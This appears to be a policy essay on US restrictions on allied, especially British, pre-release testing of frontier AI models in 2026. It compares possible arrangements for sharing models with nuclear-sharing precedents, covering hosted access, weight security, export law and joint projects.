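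The company said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It thought a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that applying the same standard to all developers would stop nearly every new model.

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, avoided a similar order by accepting restrictions before it released its new model. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of customers whose names it had shared with the government. It called this a short-term step and hoped to offer the model more widely within weeks. For allies, a voluntary arrangement like this can have much the same effect as an export ban, and they have no published order to challenge.

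### The British institute loses a model

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, again only to approved American organizations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, noted that this was the first Anthropic model the British institute had not been able to test before release. British officials told the newspaper they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Some suspected that the administration had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but they had no confirmation, and Anthropic declined to comment.

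The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the loss by letter to Liam Byrne, the MP who heads the Commons committee on business and trade. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organization outside the United States had the model. But he added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so Britain had not lost access to every leading system.

Other Europeans were further behind. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that ENISA, the European Union's cyber security agency, began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks and did not have Mythos 5.1 either.

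Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior official said the White House wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners received them. The official said that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, also describes a request for the US review to come first.

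That last claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's earlier work. The institute had helped test Fable 5 before the June launch and tested Astra before its release. The policy could have been in force all along only if American agencies had examined both models first.

A good argument for an American head start is that officials could repair any unknown flaws a new model finds in government computers before anyone abroad can look for them. A delay of a few days would do Britain little harm, but a delay until the public release would defeat much of the purpose of testing, because the institute could no longer report a weakness in the safeguards before customers had the model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* linked the request to models that the two companies had already launched on 22 September.

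The institute replied that AI risks "do not stop at national borders" and that it would keep working closely with the US government and the companies. Its caution is understandable, because it depends on being given access voluntarily, and a public quarrel with Anthropic or the White House could lose it more models. The government was more worried in private. The Financial Times had reported in August that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates British ministries, had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models.

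### The October reversal

The White House soon reversed the ban. On 11 October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed a Telegraph report that British officials could again test advanced American models. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits the change to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The next day, Narayan said that the institute would keep its pre-release access to models (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

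LBC also attributes Anthropic's refusal to share Mythos 5.1 to the White House request. Whitehall officials had suspected as much, and Anthropic had said it was coordinating with the government on wider access. But the model came out more than three weeks before the request became public, and the company had not explained its decision.

Britain succeeded in October after failing in June, perhaps because it wanted much less the second time. The carve-out described in the press would have opened the models to every British citizen and company. The institute needed access only for a team of government specialists, whose findings could also help the developers and American agencies. The White House could agree to this without giving up control over who else used the models.

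The institute still had no right to the models. It had regained access under a voluntary arrangement, which the White House had interrupted by making a request to two companies and could interrupt again the same way. Narayan prepared a speech for 12 October arguing that Britain needed to develop more of its own technology to have a greater say in how AI shapes the future. Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer as prime minister, wanted Britain to act as an "honest broker" for global AI standards and to make this the main subject of its G20 presidency. Trump had already said he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence". Britain was therefore preparing to press for international rules that he might oppose, while its testers relied on his administration's consent.

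## Do the conditions for nuclear sharing hold for frontier AI?

In the disputes of 2026, Britain wanted to use or test American models, not to own copies of them. This access corresponds to the two lowest levels of nuclear sharing, information and use under custody. The nuclear cases suggest what Britain would need to gain higher levels of sharing, but only if AI resembles nuclear technology in the respects that decided those cases.

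### Four levels of access to a model

| Level | For frontier AI | Nearest nuclear arrangement | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Test results | Bomb data for NATO aircrews | A report on weak safeguards can help an attacker |
| Use under custody | Hosted access | American bombs at European bases | Allies use the model every day |
| A sealed finished article | Weights in locked hardware on allied soil | Welded power units for Australia | A thief could copy the weights |
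| The knowledge to make it | Weights with training methods | The Mutual Defense Agreement | The ally would need vast computing power, and companies own the secrets |

An ally can learn from test results which software flaws a model finds, or how often its safeguards fail, without learning how to build the model. NATO aircrews similarly learn how to use a bomb but not how to build one. A detailed account of a failed safeguard is more sensitive, because readers could use it to get around the safeguard. The United States faced the same difficulty with France in the 1970s, when it explained the principles of the coded locks on its nuclear weapons but not the details.

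Hosted access gives the supplier firmer custody of a model than the United States has of its bombs at European air bases, because the ally has nothing on its soil to seize. But the supplier has much less control over each use. The bombs stay in their vaults until the President releases them, whereas a hosted model answers questions all day, and each answer could help someone train a rival model by distillation. Hosting a model may also let the supplier learn a good deal about the ally, which storing bombs there does not. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) warns that a state with frontier models could copy the sensitive data that foreign users send to them.

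Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares sending model weights abroad to sending low-enriched uranium from a central plant to power stations. Licensed companies or agencies in each country would receive the weights, adapt the model and offer access to it locally. Inspectors would check that nobody copied the model or retrained it for dangerous purposes. Belfield also describes chips with built-in locks that would allow a large training run to begin only after every partner had approved it cryptographically. A similar lock might control who can run a finished model. But he was describing research in progress, and governments could not yet order such chips.

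A welded reactor is also safer than a locked file of model weights, because someone who cut open an Australian power unit would still have to separate the uranium from radioactive fuel. Breaking the lock on the weights would give them the whole working model at once.

At the highest level, an ally would receive the weights and the methods for training them, much as Aldermaston received the design that became Red Snow. But Aldermaston already had its own factories and bomb material. A British laboratory with American training methods but too few chips would be more like the British scientists of 1945, who had no plutonium plant.

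### Limits of the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz groups them under the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules, with no separate category for sharing among allies. The critics she cites object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology while AI has uses throughout the economy, that software is hard to detect, that private companies do most of the research, and that AI changes quickly and unpredictably.

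Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful because two things differ, since it is worth knowing if a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. She adds that nuclear history supplies concepts for describing rivalry and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Her defence is only partly convincing, because a researcher must already understand AI well to conclude that a nuclear policy would fail, so the history contributes little except the question. Still, some of those questions are good. The 1958 amendment made officials ask whether a particular ally could keep a secret and had something to contribute, while the order of June 2026 treated every foreigner alike.

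The ease of copying is probably the most important difference for sharing among allies. The United States could give Australia three reactors and know that Australia had three, whereas a set of model weights could be copied many times and the supplier might never find out. This matters little for hosted access, in which the weights are not transferred, but it greatly weakens any plan modelled on the sealed reactor.

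Private ownership complicates a similar bargain over AI. Westinghouse was a private company too, but the government controlled who could buy its submarine reactors. Anthropic develops its models for a world market. An American president who wanted to promise Britain Anthropic's model weights would have to persuade the company, pay it or find a law to compel it.

The large number of civilian users both helps and hurts an ally. In 1946 Congress could cut off Britain with almost no harm to American business. The shutdown of June 2026 also hurt American customers, which gave both Anthropic and the government a reason to settle quickly. But an ally has more to lose when its banks and hospitals rely on a model than when its weapons laboratory is waiting for a technical drawing.

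Models also go out of date much faster than warheads. Red Snow was still a modern weapon when it entered service, three years after Britain received the design. Few people would pay much for a three-year-old AI model. The supplier therefore risks less by sharing an older model, but a single transfer is also worth less to the ally, which would soon need a newer model.

### How close is China?

The first condition is that an adversary already has the technology or is close to having it. The Soviet Union clearly met this condition in 1958, but it is less certain that China meets it in AI.

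The best evidence that China is close comes from Anthropic's own tests in June, in which a Chinese model reproduced the disputed technique for exploiting software flaws. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), published by Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. That may be so, but the Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards, so the reversal could equally show that the pressure worked.

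China is further behind by other measures. Abecassis and colleagues reported in November 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15 percent. They put the delay before openly released models, many of them Chinese, catch up with the best closed ones at about three months for certain capabilities and more than six months overall. Those estimates predate the Mythos models, and the gap could have widened or narrowed since.

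Nobody outside China can be sure what models its laboratories have built but not released. According to an article from West Point's Modern War Institute, American and British weather aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters. There is no equivalent way to detect a model running inside a Chinese data centre. American officials can test China's public models, but the results show only the minimum that China can do.

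The condition therefore holds for only some abilities. Britain has a strong claim to any ability that a released Chinese model already has, since withholding it protects nobody. Its claim is weaker for abilities that only the newest American model has, which are the ones the British institute most needs to test.

### What allies have built and what they can offer

The 1958 amendment had separate tests for an ally's contribution to mutual defense and its progress in making weapons. For AI, most leading allies would pass the first test but fail the second.

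American allies have much to contribute to frontier AI. Belfield points out that the chip industry depends on ASML in the Netherlands, on companies in Japan and South Korea, and above all on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Britain and Canada have skilled researchers and long experience of sharing intelligence with the United States. Canada, France and the Scandinavian countries could power large data centres cheaply. Allies also have data that American companies cannot collect from the internet, such as the sonar recordings that Australia and Britain bring to AUKUS.

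None of this shows that an ally can make a frontier model. Building the machines that print chips has brought a Dutch company little closer to making one, just as owning uranium mines brought Belgian companies little closer to a bomb in the 1940s. Among the European allies, France may come closest, because its company Mistral has produced models that Abecassis and colleagues describe as below the frontier but comparable to it. Google DeepMind does much of its research in London, but its American parent company owns the models. Britain's own strength is in testing. France and Britain have partly swapped positions since 1958, when Britain could make nuclear weapons and France could not.

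The same resources give allies something to offer in return. They could share the cost of data centres, which Belfield expects to reach hundreds of billions of dollars, or promise to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China. The British institute can offer its findings, which help American developers repair their safeguards before criminals find the gaps. This exchange resembles the early ones under the Mutual Defense Agreement, when each side learned from the other's solutions.

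Allies could also threaten to withhold what they have. Dutch or Japanese officials could bargain with chip equipment, as Britain did with uranium ore in 1947. Belfield thinks this gives allies some leverage but questions how far they would go, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China. Withholding equipment would also leave the allies short of chips.

### Could allies protect the weights?

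Security is a harder problem than it was in 1958 because stolen model weights are much more useful than a stolen warhead design. A spy who stole the design still had to find plutonium, but one who stole the weights would need only the computing power to run them. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) notes that this usually means a data centre, so an ordinary criminal could do little with the weights. But hostile states, which are among the thieves governments fear most, have data centres.

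RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of security for model weights, the top two of which are meant to stop determined states. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no AI company had reached even the third, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Companies may have improved since then, but if the original copy in California is poorly protected, a second copy in a British government laboratory might be the safer of the two.

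He also says the higher levels might require staff to be citizens with no close relatives in hostile countries, to seek permission to attend conferences abroad, and to work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones. AI companies would find this hard to accept because they compete for researchers from all over the world. Britain's intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories have worked under comparable rules for decades.

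Britain's record is good evidence that it can vet people and guard buildings, but weaker evidence that it could protect a model's weights while many people were using the model. Aldermaston can lock a warhead design in a safe, but a model is useful only while it is running and connected to users, and each connection is a possible route for an attacker.

Even perfect protection of the file would not keep the training methods secret. Hatz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that key ideas would leak from an AI project even if it were as secure as Los Alamos, and that rivals would stay close behind. Klaus Fuchs is the obvious precedent for such a leak. Belfield says that worries about allies keep returning to him, but adds that several of the other atomic spies were American.

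### What hold would the supplier keep?

The supplier has the most control over hosted access. According to Mondaq (2026), the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the June order. By comparison, either party to the Mutual Defense Agreement must give a year's notice before ending the exchange of information.

In June this power was also hard to use selectively, because Anthropic could not single out foreign users. Mondaq reports that the company has since changed its privacy policy to state that it may collect users' nationality and citizenship. If it does so reliably, a future administration could cut off Britain alone, with much less disruption to American users. Better control would then make a cut-off more likely, disappointing allies who hoped it would make the United States more willing to share.

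Once weights had left the country, the supplier would depend on locks, inspectors and the ally's need for the next model to control their use. That need would give the supplier more leverage than anything comparable in the nuclear cases. Britain could have kept using Red Snow for years after a quarrel with Washington, but a model that received no updates would fall behind within months. This leverage works only on an ally that wants to stay at the frontier, and it would not stop anyone from using a stolen copy or doing harm with an older model.

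For most purposes, hosted access therefore meets the condition of control, but it gives the United States more control than the ally would like. American officials have little reason to move up to the sealed level when they can supply nearly the same service through hosted access and keep the power to stop it.

### Who has the authority to share?

American nuclear law, under the U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission*, bars the government from exchanging Restricted Data with other nations except by the routes Congress has provided. An ally at least knows what those routes require. An AI developer may sell access to almost anyone until the government finds a way to stop it, and no law comparable to the 1958 amendment sets out how an ally can qualify.

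Officials have relied on export law instead, but it suits hosted models badly. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that export controls regulate goods, software and technical information that cross borders. A hosted model stays in the United States while people abroad use its abilities. Hoefer adds that the rules assume one party sends an identifiable item to another, but customers can use a hosted model at any moment. It is unclear whether the export would be the weights, the act of answering or the ability itself.

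The history of controls on software is also discouraging. Sherman (2026), in the Solicitors Journal article *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, writes that controls on intangible goods have worked far less well than controls on physical ones. In the 1990s, for example, the United States tried to keep strong encryption from foreigners, but free versions spread around the world anyway, and the rules mainly hurt American companies. Sherman acknowledges that frontier models are easier to control, because developers keep them on their own computers and most people could not run them. This advantage shrinks as openly released models improve.

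Other laws do not fill the gap. According to the Harvard Law Review, a Biden administration rule would have put model weights on the export control list, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025. Sanctions law can cover some cloud services but exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that an answer could be controlled technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item. But the June letter named whole models rather than particular answers.

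NATO's nuclear sharing suggests a better legal form for hosted access, because it rests on agreements about custody and use rather than on a transfer of the weapons. A similar agreement could specify which British users may access a model, for what purposes, and what happens if the United States wants to stop them. Export law would still suit the model's weights, since sending a file abroad is a transfer in the ordinary sense.

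### A British request under the rules of 1958

Suppose that in September 2026, after Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1, Britain had asked Washington for a copy of the model's weights to test in a secure government laboratory. Such a request is plausible, since Belfield expects that thorough testing may require access to the weights. Suppose also that Congress had copied the conditions for sharing atomic weapon information, which are still in force in the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*, and applied them to frontier models.

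| Gate | Britain's position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The President finds that sharing promotes security without unreasonable risk | British testers might find flaws that Americans had missed, but a theft would expose the whole model | Unlikely that month |
| The ally contributes substantially to mutual defense under an international arrangement | NATO, AUKUS and shared intelligence | Pass |
| The ally has made substantial progress in development | No British-owned frontier model | Fail, on the ordinary meaning |
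| The information is necessary to improve the ally's own capability | It would improve British testing, but Britain has no frontier model of its own to improve | Fail |
| A formal agreement guarantees security and limits onward transfer | Only a voluntary arrangement with the developers | Fail, but fixable |
| Congress has sixty days to object | Congress has not considered such a request | Unknown |

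The presidential finding would have depended heavily on timing. In September the White House was delaying even hosted tests, so it would hardly have approved sharing a copy of the weights. Its reversal in October suggests that by then it considered the smaller risk of hosted tests reasonable.

Britain could negotiate the missing agreement fairly easily. It already has laboratories, vetting and rules on onward transfer that satisfy the United States for nuclear secrets, although the Mutual Defense Agreement covers only atomic information. The main obstacle is progress in development, because Britain has no frontier model and an agreement would not give it one.

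A request for hosted testing would have been much more likely to succeed, because the amendment set no progress requirement for sharing information needed in defense planning. A British official could fairly argue that testing an American model helps Britain prepare for attacks by a Chinese model with similar abilities.

### Could skill at testing count as progress?

The 1958 amendment to the US Atomic Energy Act requires progress in developing weapons, so a country with excellent instruments for measuring explosions but no bomb would not have qualified.

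The reasons behind the test help Britain's case more, but only up to a point. Congress wanted to help an existing nuclear power without creating a new one, and skill at testing models does not make Britain the equivalent of an existing power. The institute may know better than some developers how a safeguard breaks, but that does not mean it knows how to train a model. The training methods would be new to Britain, so by sharing them the United States would help to create another frontier developer.

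Congress also wanted the United States to receive something useful in return. An ally that is good at testing models can meet this condition, because developers want its findings. On this view, an ally should qualify if it is advanced in the particular work for which it needs the information. Britain could then receive details of safeguards, unreleased models and perhaps weights under guard, but not training methods.

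In 1994 Congress amended American nuclear law to let the President share Restricted Data with another country, even one without a weapons program, to account for weapons material, verify treaties and set classification standards. The President must find that the exchange promotes the security of both countries and carries no unreasonable risk. An AI equivalent of this provision would suit the institute better than one modeled on the test for weapon designs.

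It would also require more trust than its modest purpose implies. Jeffrey Ding's research on nuclear safety cooperation, as summarised by Hatz, found that exchanges about complex safety technology depend on close technical contact, during which each side may expose sensitive information. A tester who understands why a safeguard fails has learned something about the model behind it. Other allies would ask for the same treatment, and Japan or France could build a testing institute much faster than Britain built a bomb. Skill at testing would therefore be a poor way to limit an exception to one country.

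### An American-led project

Belfield's proposal would let allies help build frontier models instead of asking for access afterwards. The United States, its allies and the leading companies would jointly pay for a huge computing centre and train models there. He bases the plan on the F-35 fighter program, in which allied countries share the cost. Their contributions affect how much technology they receive, which contracts their companies can bid for and how early they get the aircraft. The partners would begin with a pilot project, expand it if it succeeded, and later merge the remaining private and national projects into it.

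He compares this plan with leaving development to private companies or to one national government. He ranks the allied project first on five of seven qualities: legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse. It comes second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. The scores are his own judgments, which he presents as a contribution to a debate. His score for keeping the peace seems generous. He argues that an adversary would fear a surprise attack less if several governments had to know about it, but the plan for a jointly owned NATO missile fleet alarmed the Soviet Union.

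The project would meet several of the conditions for sharing. The computers would be in the United States under American guard, allies would pay part of the bill, and the US government would keep the final decision. That last feature is a serious weakness for the allies. They could complain or withdraw, but Belfield expects them to have no formal vote. An ally could spend billions and still receive only hosted access, which the United States could interrupt.

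Britain made a similar bargain when it joined the American atomic project in 1943, and Belfield notes that the Americans shut Britain out after the war. He also says that Britain had no part in wartime decisions, which overlooks its right of consent under the Quebec Agreement. But that right was secret and did not last, so a formal vote in an AI project would not be enough unless a legislature knew about and accepted it.

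### A project without the United States

Abecassis and colleagues would have other countries build frontier models together. They call these countries "bridge powers", meaning mid-sized economies with substantial AI resources of their own. At present, the authors argue, such a country must choose between depending on foreign models and falling behind. They compare four strategies:

- Importing closed models is cheap at first, but the supplier can restrict access, and the importer is usually several months behind.
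- Using openly released models reduces this dependence, but their developers may stop releasing the most capable ones for security reasons.
- Supporting a national company is expensive, and each country duplicates the others' infrastructure.
- A joint project lets the members share the cost of training, which is the same however many people use the model.

The last point is the strongest part of their case, especially as the members would own the result together.

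In October 2025 the United States had computing capacity equal to about 1,079,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. The other six members of the G7 together had about 79,000, or roughly 7 percent as much. Five new European centres are expected to have more than 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027, which would add substantially to Europe's capacity, but American companies are building too. The leading computing cluster is projected to cost $20.6 billion in 2028, so Europe's commitments of more than €20 billion would pay for about one.

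They are more optimistic about recruiting researchers, because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left home decades ago and now have laboratories, colleagues and large salaries in California. A new project might attract some of them, but it could not count on most. It would also need advanced chips, and the US government could slow the project down because American designers such as Nvidia are central to the supply chain.

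The paper calls a joint project the only viable way to reach the frontier at a bearable cost without losing sovereignty, but this is too strong. A project that stayed a year behind could not match the best American cyber model, but it would still be useful for running a hospital or a tax office. It could also improve the members' bargaining position, as the paper notes. A respectable European model might help them obtain American technology, as Britain's own weapons program helped Britain do in 1958, even if they then preferred to use an American model.

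### American control with access on terms

The least ambitious course is for the United States to keep national control over frontier models but give allies access on written terms. This is closest to what already happens, and it requires the least security from allies because the weights stay where they are. Allies lack any assurance that the access will last.

The nuclear agreements contain several terms that governments could adapt. American agencies could have a fixed period to examine a new model and repair their own systems. The British institute would then receive the model before its public release. The United States could suspend access immediately in an emergency but would have to explain why to the British government, and it would have to give several months' notice before withdrawing access permanently. Britain would promise not to pass on what it learned without consent. The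 developers would have to join the arrangement because they own the models and run the computers.

Such an agreement would still leave Britain dependent, and a determined president could declare an emergency whenever he wanted. AUKUS has the same problem, since the United States can decline to sell Australia a submarine without penalty. But a notice period would help a bank or a power company, which needs time to move its work to another model. It would also be a small concession for the United States, because officials who feared a particular flaw could still stop access the same day.

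The terms would be more durable if Congress put them into law, but it might refuse. A president could instead make the agreement alone and begin with pre-release testing, which the October decision has already restored. Placing weights on allied soil could wait until engineers have shown that the locks work and the developers have shown that they can protect the originals.
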